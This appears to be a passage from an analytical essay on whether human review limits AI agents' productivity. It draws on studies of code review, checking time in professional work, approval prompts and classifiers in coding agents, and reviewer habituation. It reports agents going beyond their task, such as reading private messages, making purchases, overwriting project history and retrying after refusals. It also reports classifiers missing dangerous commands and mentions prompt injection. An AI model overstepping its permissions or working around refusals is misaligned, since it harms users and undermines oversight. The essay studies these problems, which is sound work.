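Review slowed down at both the company with the target and Chen and Stratton's 655 firms wherever people kept reviewing carefully, so the two cases are more alike than they seem. Most of the 655 firms seem to have kept sending changes to people and accepted the wait. The company with the target sent fewer changes through careful review, and its count of merged pull requests doubled. Human attention limited output only to the extent that managers insisted on careful review, which is the policy choice in the second step of the argument for removing people.

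Agents may also have had little to do with the thinner reviews. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers across 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. Those developers may have been using AI in other ways, which would make them an imperfect comparison. The result still weakens the inference from a single company, where automated review reached everyone at about the same time and left no unaffected group for comparison.

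### Did more faults get through?

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly at the 655 firms, and the estimate was slightly negative. Woodruff takes this to mean that review was working. In this view, agents submitted more and worse code, but reviewers sent the bad part back, so users noticed no difference. The extra comments and the modest rise in finished work fit this explanation, but another possibility is that a task now takes more pull requests than it used to.

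The company with the target reviewed far less by hand, and its coarse measures of quality held steady too. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because something broke. Reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests per developer grew to 1.8 times, so reverts became a slightly smaller share of the total. He and colleagues also found that in the week or two after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

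If 99 changes made without human review do no more visible damage per change than 11 did, human review of those changes might not have prevented many reverts. That would weaken the case for having people review every change. But the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the company may have chosen safer changes to let through. He and colleagues could not separate these possibilities.

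Reverts and bug reports also capture only the faults that somebody notices soon. He et al. had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and Chen and Stratton had no outage data either, according to Woodruff. Both results are fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about rare, expensive failures, which are a large part of the reason for having an approval step.

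### Poorer drafts, stricter rules or weak demand?

Agents might slow review because they submit too much or because what they submit is worse. The August version of Chen and Stratton's paper found that a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, which is evidence that the work was worse. An AI-generated article about that version, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed flat. If so, the increase was not just due to bigger changes.

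An increase in volume alone could have produced the longer waits, so they don't show whether the drafts also got worse. Suppose the reviewer in the queueing example, who can check ten pieces a day, receives five a day and is therefore only half busy. Each piece takes 0.2 days on average to get through review. If arrivals rise by 35.7%, as pull requests did, and quality stays the same, the average rises by about 56%, to 0.31 days. Time to approval rose by almost exactly that much. (The close match is a coincidence, since real firms have many reviewers with different workloads.) The extra revisions and comments are better evidence of poorer drafts, because a reviewer with more changes to check has no reason to criticize each one more.

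By contrast, he and colleagues found that AI-written changes at their company drew about 9% more comments from people but went through no more rounds of review than other changes. They take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more, not that authors had more to redo. I am wary of that reading because reviewers there were approving more and more changes without comment, and a hurried reviewer asks for fewer revisions whatever the quality of the change.

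Poorer drafts would be one cause of the review bottleneck rather than an alternative to it, because each accepted piece would need more reviews. In the earlier leverage example, a person accepts 80% of what the agent submits and leverage is 4.6. If acceptance fell to 60%, leverage would drop to 3.7. Better agents, or authors who check the agent's work before submitting it, would mean fewer bad drafts to review, but a company with too many good drafts needs more reviewers or fewer reviews.

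Stricter rules could also slow approval even if reviewers spend no more time reading. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Pipeline Mag reports that a junior engineer elsewhere said "code review was still the bottleneck". The one senior engineer who could approve changes on that project looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. Letting a second person approve changes would help that project immediately, and far more than faster reading would.

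If a firm introduces such a rule after adopting agents, Chen and Stratton's method counts it as an effect of the agents. Their figures therefore can't separate the time reviewers need from the time that new rules add, and we can't judge from two interviews how common such rules are. The company that He and colleagues studied moved towards automatic approval, and AI-written changes still took longer to review. So the delay can occur without stricter rules, though they may account for some of it at other firms.

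Weak demand may also explain why companies are releasing little extra software. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. People have limited time to spend on apps, and faster review would not change that.

That finding bears on how much the extra software is worth, and weak demand may partly explain why new apps aren't used more. But weak demand doesn't explain well why a pull request takes 56% longer to get approved. A firm with nothing useful left to build has little reason to move its engineers into reviewing, yet Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. App stores also leave out most of the software that businesses write for themselves or for each other.

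Code also goes through human steps other than review before it reaches users. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly lists product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance, infrastructure and release processes as the real constraints on shipping. Any of these could hold back releases in Demirer and colleagues' data, or resolved issues in Chen and Stratton's, which count only work that has gone live. The evidence that review slowed down is therefore stronger than the evidence that review alone kept output from rising.

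### Where the labor went

Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labor fell by 22.7% while review labor rose by 43.4%. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, so if these estimates are comparable, coding labor per pull request fell by about 43% and review labor per pull request rose by only about 6%. That would mean most of the 56% increase in time to approval was waiting.

Total hours fall only if engineers used to spend more than about 1.9 hours coding for every hour reviewing. If they spent four hours coding for every hour reviewing, those five hours become about 4.5, and with 13.7% more issues resolved, output per hour rises by about 26%. If they had split their time equally, output per hour would rise by only 3%.

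Even 26% is far below the leverage of 4.6 in the worked example. That example covered a single job given entirely to an agent, while the firms' figures average over all their engineers and code, including work that no agent touched. The 26% amounts to modest, partial labor substitution.

In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment, despite the saving. They ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. For engineers alone, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a modest reduction in engineering jobs remains possible.

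Counting hours also leaves out the cost of the tools. At the company with the target, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level over the same period, so AI spending per pull request grew more than tenfold.

Companies that build the agents still need people too. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how much of the work was review, because it counts a change whether the person spent a minute or a day on it, and steering includes telling the agent what to build as well as correcting it. Agents made at most about 12% of changes without human help, and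 people may still have approved some of those.

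## How long does checking take in professional work outside software?

When people have to check every piece of an agent's work, the gain depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the job by hand. If checking takes a quarter as long, even a perfect agent can make people at most four times as fast. Most studies of AI at work measure only the total time for a job, but OpenAI has published an estimate of checking time that covers dozens of occupations.

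### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in which people work mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product the professional made in response. To score an AI model, other professionals in the same occupation compare its work with the human version, without being told which is which, and say which is better.

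The researchers estimated how long 220 of the tasks take to do and to check. The professionals reported how long their tasks take in real life, and others in the occupation corrected any figures that looked wrong. The tasks took an average of 404 minutes. Software timed the graders, counting only the first time each grader saw a task. Review took an average of 109 minutes, or 27% as long as the work itself.

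Patwardhan and colleagues then consider a person who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if the result isn't good enough:

speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

H is the time the job takes by hand, M is the model's time, R is the review time, and w is the share of results the person accepts.

Suppose a job takes 400 minutes by hand and 100 minutes to review, and the model finishes almost instantly. If the reviewer accepts 40% of results, each job takes 100 minutes of review plus an average of 240 minutes of redoing failures, so the work goes about 1.2 times as fast. The speed-up rises to 2.9 times if the reviewer accepts 90%, and to 4 times with a perfect model. If the reviewer accepts less than a quarter of the results, using the model takes longer than doing the work by hand.

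GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, 90 times as fast as the professionals if nobody checks the result. With review and w at 39%, the speed-up falls to 1.12. The most recent score against human experts seems to be 84.9%, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026). At that score, the speed-up is about 2.4 if review still takes 109 minutes and the model's own time is negligible.

| Model | Share accepted | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
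| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.5 (calculated here) | 84.9% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Perfect model | 100% | 3.7 | 3.7 |

(OpenAI's 84.9% counts ties as well as wins. The paper defines w as wins only, but CoinGeek reports that GPT-5 won or drew 38.8% of the time, so the paper's 39% probably includes ties too.)

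The last column assumes that the person keeps asking for new attempts until one is acceptable. It uses the earlier leverage formula but leaves out specification time and adds the model's time. With GPT-4o, the person would need eight reviews on average, or more than 14 hours, to get one acceptable result. The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, although Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people also improve their prompts and get faster at reviewing.

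In the one-try calculation, the average time per task fell from 360 minutes with GPT-5 to 170 with GPT-5.5. Review takes 109 minutes in both cases, so its share of the total rose from 30% to 64%. A perfect model would save only another 61 minutes.

Newer models are probably better than GPT-5.5 at these tasks, but their published scores don't give a value for w. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports only an Elo rating, which ranks models against each other. The strongest GPT-5.6 model is 254 points above GPT-5.5, so by the standard Elo formula it would win about 81% of comparisons between the two. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which had Claude Opus 5.5 in first place in November 2026, also compares models only with each other. A higher w would make limited difference anyway,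 because the speed-up can't pass 3.7 unless review gets faster.

### How reliable is the 27%?

The 109 minutes is how long graders took to compare pieces of work, not how long a person would take to approve one for use. Graders had to learn each task from scratch and read a human version as well, whereas someone who had assigned the job would already know what it involved. But graders only had to decide which version was better, and nobody would hold them responsible for a mistake they missed. Approving a piece of work could therefore take much more or much less than 109 minutes.

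How long the tasks take by hand is also uncertain. Another table in the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, instead of 6.7, which would raise the ceiling from 3.7 to 5.2.

The formula also counts any result that loses to the expert's as a failure, which is often too strict. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If people accepted everything else, they would accept about 82% of GPT-5's work, and the speed-up would be 2.2 instead of 1.12. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) avoids choosing a standard by letting the time needed to fix a failed draft range from zero to that of a full redo, which gives GPT-5 a speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56.

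Some of the omissions make AI look better than it is. GDPval's requests contain all the necessary context, which somebody has to write down. If writing it took half an hour, the speed-up with GPT-5.5 would fall from 2.4 to 2.0. Models also did worse on longer tasks, so failed tasks take longer to redo than the average task. The calculation also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that get past review, even though experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

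However, the formula counts review time only for the AI, so it understates the speed-up at the many companies that also review their employees' work. If reviewing a person's draft also took 109 minutes, the speed-up with GPT-5.5 would be about 2.8 and the ceiling would be 4.7.

I think 27% is a reasonable starting point for professional work in general, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two for any particular job.

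### Does better AI take less time to check?

So far R has stayed at 109 minutes however good the model gets. A sensible reviewer would presumably spend less time on a model that rarely makes mistakes. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. The checking time that minimizes total cost is then:

checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − r)

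Here q is the share of drafts with an error, κ is the average time needed to find an error in a draft that has one, r is the time needed to fix it, and c is the time lost later if nobody finds it. When q is below the threshold q†, checking takes more time than it saves.

In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to fix it, and ten hours to deal with one that gets through. Checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts have an error. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% have an error, but less than a minute if 1% do. So the limit that review puts on the speed-up can rise a long way as errors become rare.

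However, the reviewer has to know how rare errors are. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, somebody would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The model also assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters. Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers rather than people. The formula predicts that reviewers adjust their effort gradually, but in 96% of cases the AI reviewers checked either nothing or everything.

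### Law

Lawyers answer to the court for what they file, even if AI wrote the draft. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court that contained fabricated citations and other AI errors. Opposing lawyers found the errors after the firm's own review had missed them. Frey also reports that a federal judge in Texas now requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language using traditional legal research.

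How long it takes to check a legal brief depends on what the lawyer checks for. Suppose a brief takes ten hours to write by hand and cites 30 cases. If confirming that each case exists takes two minutes, checking takes an hour, and AI can make the work at most ten times faster. If the lawyer spends ten minutes on each case to make sure it supports the argument, checking takes five hours, and the maximum speedup falls to two. Finding out whether the draft missed a better case could mean redoing most of the research, and AI would then save very little time.

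These times are made up, but they show why a single ratio for law wouldn't mean much without a stated standard of checking. Frey calls the cost of checking a "verification tax" but doesn't estimate its size. GDPval doesn't provide an estimate for law either, because its average covers all 44 occupations and its graders weren't certifying anything to a court. A useful study would time lawyers as they write filings without AI and as they verify AI drafts to the standard a judge requires.

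Checking also includes work that lawyers used to do while writing. Lawyers who write a brief themselves read the cases along the way, and they still have to read them when AI writes the draft. This is why Frey argues that people who check AI output need the same expertise that AI is supposed to replace.

### Accounting

*Your Finance Agent's Bottleneck Is You* (Emani, 2026) compares approval in software and finance. In software, a change can pass because the tests succeed. In Emani's finance example, a human auditor reviews the work, and the controller (the manager in charge of a company's accounts) signs off under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. Agents could review each other's work, but Emani asks who would be accountable for a mistake. He proposes automating the steps in between and keeping a person to validate the result.

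Emani works for a company that sells finance agents, and the talk includes no measurements of review time. A duty to sign also doesn't necessarily mean that somebody must check every entry. A controller can sign off on a whole set of accounts after colleagues have checked a sample of them. The signature authorizes the accounts, but the amount of checking behind it can vary a great deal.

The figures AI companies publish about accounting mostly cover how long the model took or when a project finished. According to OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a 50-tab workbook in half the time its predecessor took. If the model's time fell from 20 minutes to 10, and an accountant then spent three hours reviewing the workbook, the whole job would be only 5% shorter.

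OpenAI also reports that its finance team used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms (71,637 pages) and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. Reading those pages at one minute each would take a person nearly 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. We can't tell from the two weeks how many pages anyone read or how many hours of work the team saved. Accounting needs the same kind of timed comparison as law.

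### Science

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research with AI, argues that the length of an answer is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A researcher may quickly confirm a long summary of familiar work but need days to investigate an assumption behind a short answer. Checking may involve reading sources, reproducing a calculation or running an experiment, so a single ratio of checking time to length is unlikely to hold across science.

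*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, they said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI's output.

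The backlog fits the idea that when AI speeds up one step, work piles up at the next. But it isn't good evidence of a limit on human review, because a hypothesis can be waiting for an experiment rather than for approval. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, using the same survey, that AI helps less in the laboratory. More equipment or laboratory robots could shorten that queue without any scientist reading faster. The demand for verification is more relevant, but a survey answer about it doesn't show how many hours checking takes.

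The seven-hour figure also comes from the scientists' own estimates, and such estimates can be far off. Lijo notes that in one experiment, software developers' estimates of how much AI had sped them up were off by about 40 percentage points.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when a request needed more expertise. These follow-ups show that checking is common and concentrated on harder work, but not how long it takes. They also leave out any checking done outside the chat, such as looking up a source or repeating an analysis.

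### Time spent correcting AI output

The developer experiment, run by the AI evaluation organization METR, is one of the few to record correction time separately. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. In Lijo's reanalysis, they spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task fixing their work after review when they could use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and results from programmers using these older tools are limited evidence about other professions in 2026.

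Lijo collects several experiments outside software that measured total time and quality. The totals include any time people spent checking or correcting AI output.

| Work | Change in time with AI | Change in quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional writing | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consulting tasks that suited the AI | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
| Consulting task chosen because the AI handled it badly | 18–30% less | 14–25 percentage points more wrong answers |
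| Physicians working through cases | About two minutes more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |

In the writing experiment and the consulting tasks that suited the AI, people saved time and produced better work, so checking can't have used up all the time the AI saved. Frey cites a similar result from customer support, where an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, and attributes it partly to standardized tasks that made the AI's suggestions easy to judge. Physicians took longer but reasoned better, so the extra time wasn't all wasted.

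The consulting task that didn't suit the AI shows why total time can mislead. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They each saved 11.5 minutes but gave about 24 more wrong answers per 100 consultants. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using on this task only if catching and correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than doing the whole task without AI.

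The consultants may have saved that time by checking too little, either because they trusted GPT-4 too much or because a wrong answer in an experiment had few consequences for them. Lijo points out that the published data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by telling participants the AI's error rate on the task, or by raising the stakes for some of them, and seeing who checks for longer.

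## How many errors does human approval catch?

A person can spend time on approval and still miss mistakes, as the consultants with GPT-4 may have done. The value of approval depends on which mistakes it stops and how much harm they would have caused.

### Requests to run a single command

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its users before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. In August 2026, Anthropic switched most individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called a classifier, judges each risky-looking action and either blocks it or lets it run without asking the user.

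A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were fine, so the 97% approval rate doesn't show that users were careless. To measure what users miss, researchers have to plant dangerous commands and count how many the users catch.

Anthropic measured how often paid testers reject dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, which ran in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and a classifier blocked 937 (89%).

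Anthropic also reports that testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked, but rejected only six that it allowed. The other two numbers can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having a person review the commands that the classifier let through would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Commands that the classifier misses may also be hard for people to spot, although six cases are too few to be sure.

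The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which is more useful to customers when it runs without interruption.

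Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests wear people out and that the classifier is the better solution. But Willison notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that auto mode also stops prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

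The classifier did slightly worse on real cases. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so attentive users should be good at catching this kind of error. The post calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

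Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

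People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and let through 94.1% of the actions it required.

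Some of their approvals probably weren't mistakes. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%.

Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 requests and should have refused more than a third of them, and each request described the action in plain language. Requests from coding agents are often harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents use file systems, notes that approval requests show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A short, routine-looking command can start a script that does almost anything. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the paper covers. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking,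 and in 31 the request contained too little information.

Reducing the number of requests may not be enough. In another of Yan's groups, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent people only the other ten to review, including all seven that went too far. People in this group still blocked only 53.9% of the actions that went too far.

Yan's participants took about eight seconds per request. If a coding agent's requests take as long and one command in 10,000 is dangerous, answering 10,000 requests takes about 22 hours and, at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, stops an average of 0.136 dangerous commands. That time is worth spending only if a dangerous command does more than about 160 hours' worth of damage. If a classifier has already screened the commands, the person stops so few more that the threshold rises to about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. Losing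 a company's main database could easily do more damage than that, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For everyday commands, approval would take more time than it saves.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Habituation and automation bias could explain why people approve so much. Habituation means responding less to a signal the more often it appears, and automation bias means accepting what a machine recommends instead of looking for evidence. Both could make human approval less effective as agents improve, because people get used to approving when they rarely have a reason to reject.

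Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The drop suggests habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Randomizing when each tester saw the command would help rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor did so.

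*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers over time, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. In the same repositories, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell, which is some evidence against Awan's explanation that code review became less strict in general, for reasons that have little to do with agents.

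But the agents also improved during 2025, and Yu and colleagues couldn't measure the quality of their code. They favor habituation as the explanation because reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut back most on comments. Sensible reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code were getting better.

A controlled experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide which work is faulty. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

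In the first half of the session, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects, or 27.8%. They then saw the results of their first three solutions, and in the second half they fixed 18 of 35, or 51.4%. Feedback may have made them more careful, but every participant received it, so practice could also explain some of the improvement.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

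Seeing the agent fail seems to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. The size of the drop is very uncertain with so few cases, but a single success may have been enough to restore their trust. If so, people reviewing an agent that rarely fails would be less alert most of the time.

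In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code. About half had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Half also said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its requests for approval carefully. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43%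 of those who knew of none.

Wu and colleagues suggest that approval requests are harder to assess than code. A reviewer can return to a code change, which is a finished text, but someone answering a request has to predict what a command will do while in the middle of other work. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without checking it closely can be reasonable.

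Fatigue and deadlines may matter as well as trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because users may just need to keep working. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

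### When the checker is weaker than the worker

The reviewers described so far could have caught the mistakes if they had looked hard enough. Careful review can also do harm when the agent is better at the work than the reviewer, because the reviewer may reject good work.

Suppose a checker catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. If 40 of 100 answers are faulty, the checker rejects 32 faulty answers and three sound ones. If the agent improves until only two in 100 are faulty, a checker with the same error rates rejects an average of 1.6 faulty answers and 4.9 sound ones, so about three quarters of its rejections are mistakes.

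For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts who had already solved them. The researchers at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, all of those answers from Astra were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

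Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, for which they asked physicists to re-examine answers marked wrong on six physics tests. On the three tests that drew on published exercises, the question, the reference solution or the grading was at fault in 148 of 152 cases, and the AI in only four. This overstates how often human checkers are wrong, because software that couldn't recognize the same formula in a different form did much of the grading. For these three tests, the physicists also reviewed only questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, and those questions are the most likely to have faulty reference solutions.

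In both studies, though, people found the errors once a disagreement made them look again. So weaker checkers can still be useful if they treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate rather than reject. But if the expert and the AI had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look again.

Chess has a longer record of people working with stronger machines. Gwern says human slips increasingly decided games from around 2007, but the evidence from those years is mixed. *Modeling the Centaur* reports that human-machine teams beat both the best people and the best machines in tournaments between 2005 and 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later chess program to compare 850 team performances in those tournaments with about as many by computers alone. Teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for matching the program's moves, but their average error was slightly larger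 than the computers'.

By 2022, chess programs made few errors for people to catch. In correspondence chess, players may use programs freely and think about a move for days. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that the winner of the 32nd world championship won two games. One opponent had apparently entered a move incorrectly, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Only one of the other 120 games ended in an ordinary win. A player can always accept the program's move, so human involvement need not make the play worse. But a person can improve on the program only by overruling it when it is wrong, and at this level it hardly ever makes a mistake serious enough to lose the game.

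Chess is unusually favorable to machines because its rules define what counts as winning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. That can happen only if people overrule correct answers or accept wrong ones often enough to outweigh the errors they fix.

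Those experiments predate most of today's agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite more recent work in which agents did better with human guidance than on their own. Those agents got stuck and misread instructions in ways that an ordinary user could correct. The physics results from autumn 2026 suggest the opposite, but they cover calculations with one correct answer. Chandra and colleagues still think agents need human experts to choose which questions are worth asking.

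### Small actions, plans and finished work

People who are worse than an agent at the work may still know better than the agent what they want. This may be why they push back on plans so much more than on commands. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. A plan shows how the agent understands the task before it has done much work, so little has to be redone if a misunderstanding is corrected then.

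*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers already oversee agents at several stages. They set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result.

However, the 39% is a rejection rate, not a share of errors caught. Users may reject a plan because they have a better idea or want more detail. None of these experiments tested plans the way Anthropic tested commands, by planting flaws and counting how many people noticed, so reviewing plans is promising but unproven.

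Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people checking a web-browsing agent's answers often accepted a wrong one because the process behind it seemed reasonable. The researchers tested three ways of summarizing the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and did best with a summary of what the task required. The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements along with the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each of these studies had only 12 participants.

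Deciding in advance helps only if people commit to a decision. A third group in Yan's experiment could set standing rules for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. In 114 of their 140 rules, the group told the agent to ask each time. They then approved two thirds of the requests that went beyond the task, a larger share than either of the other groups did.

How many errors people catch in finished work depends heavily on the work and the reviewer. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed from 8% to 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task. Beginners fixed about 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Reviewing finished work isn't always worth the time. At the company with the productivity target, reverts grew no faster than output as human review declined.

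Still, reviewers' time would probably do more good elsewhere. At eight seconds per request, a person would spend 27 minutes reviewing a job with 200 requests and, at the testers' rate, would stop about one in seven dangerous commands. In the programming experiment, people who fixed a hidden defect finished the whole task in less than 11 minutes on average.

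## Which tasks escape the limit?

Human attention limits what agents can produce only if somebody has a good reason to check each piece of their work. On average, a review is worthwhile if:

p × d × L > c

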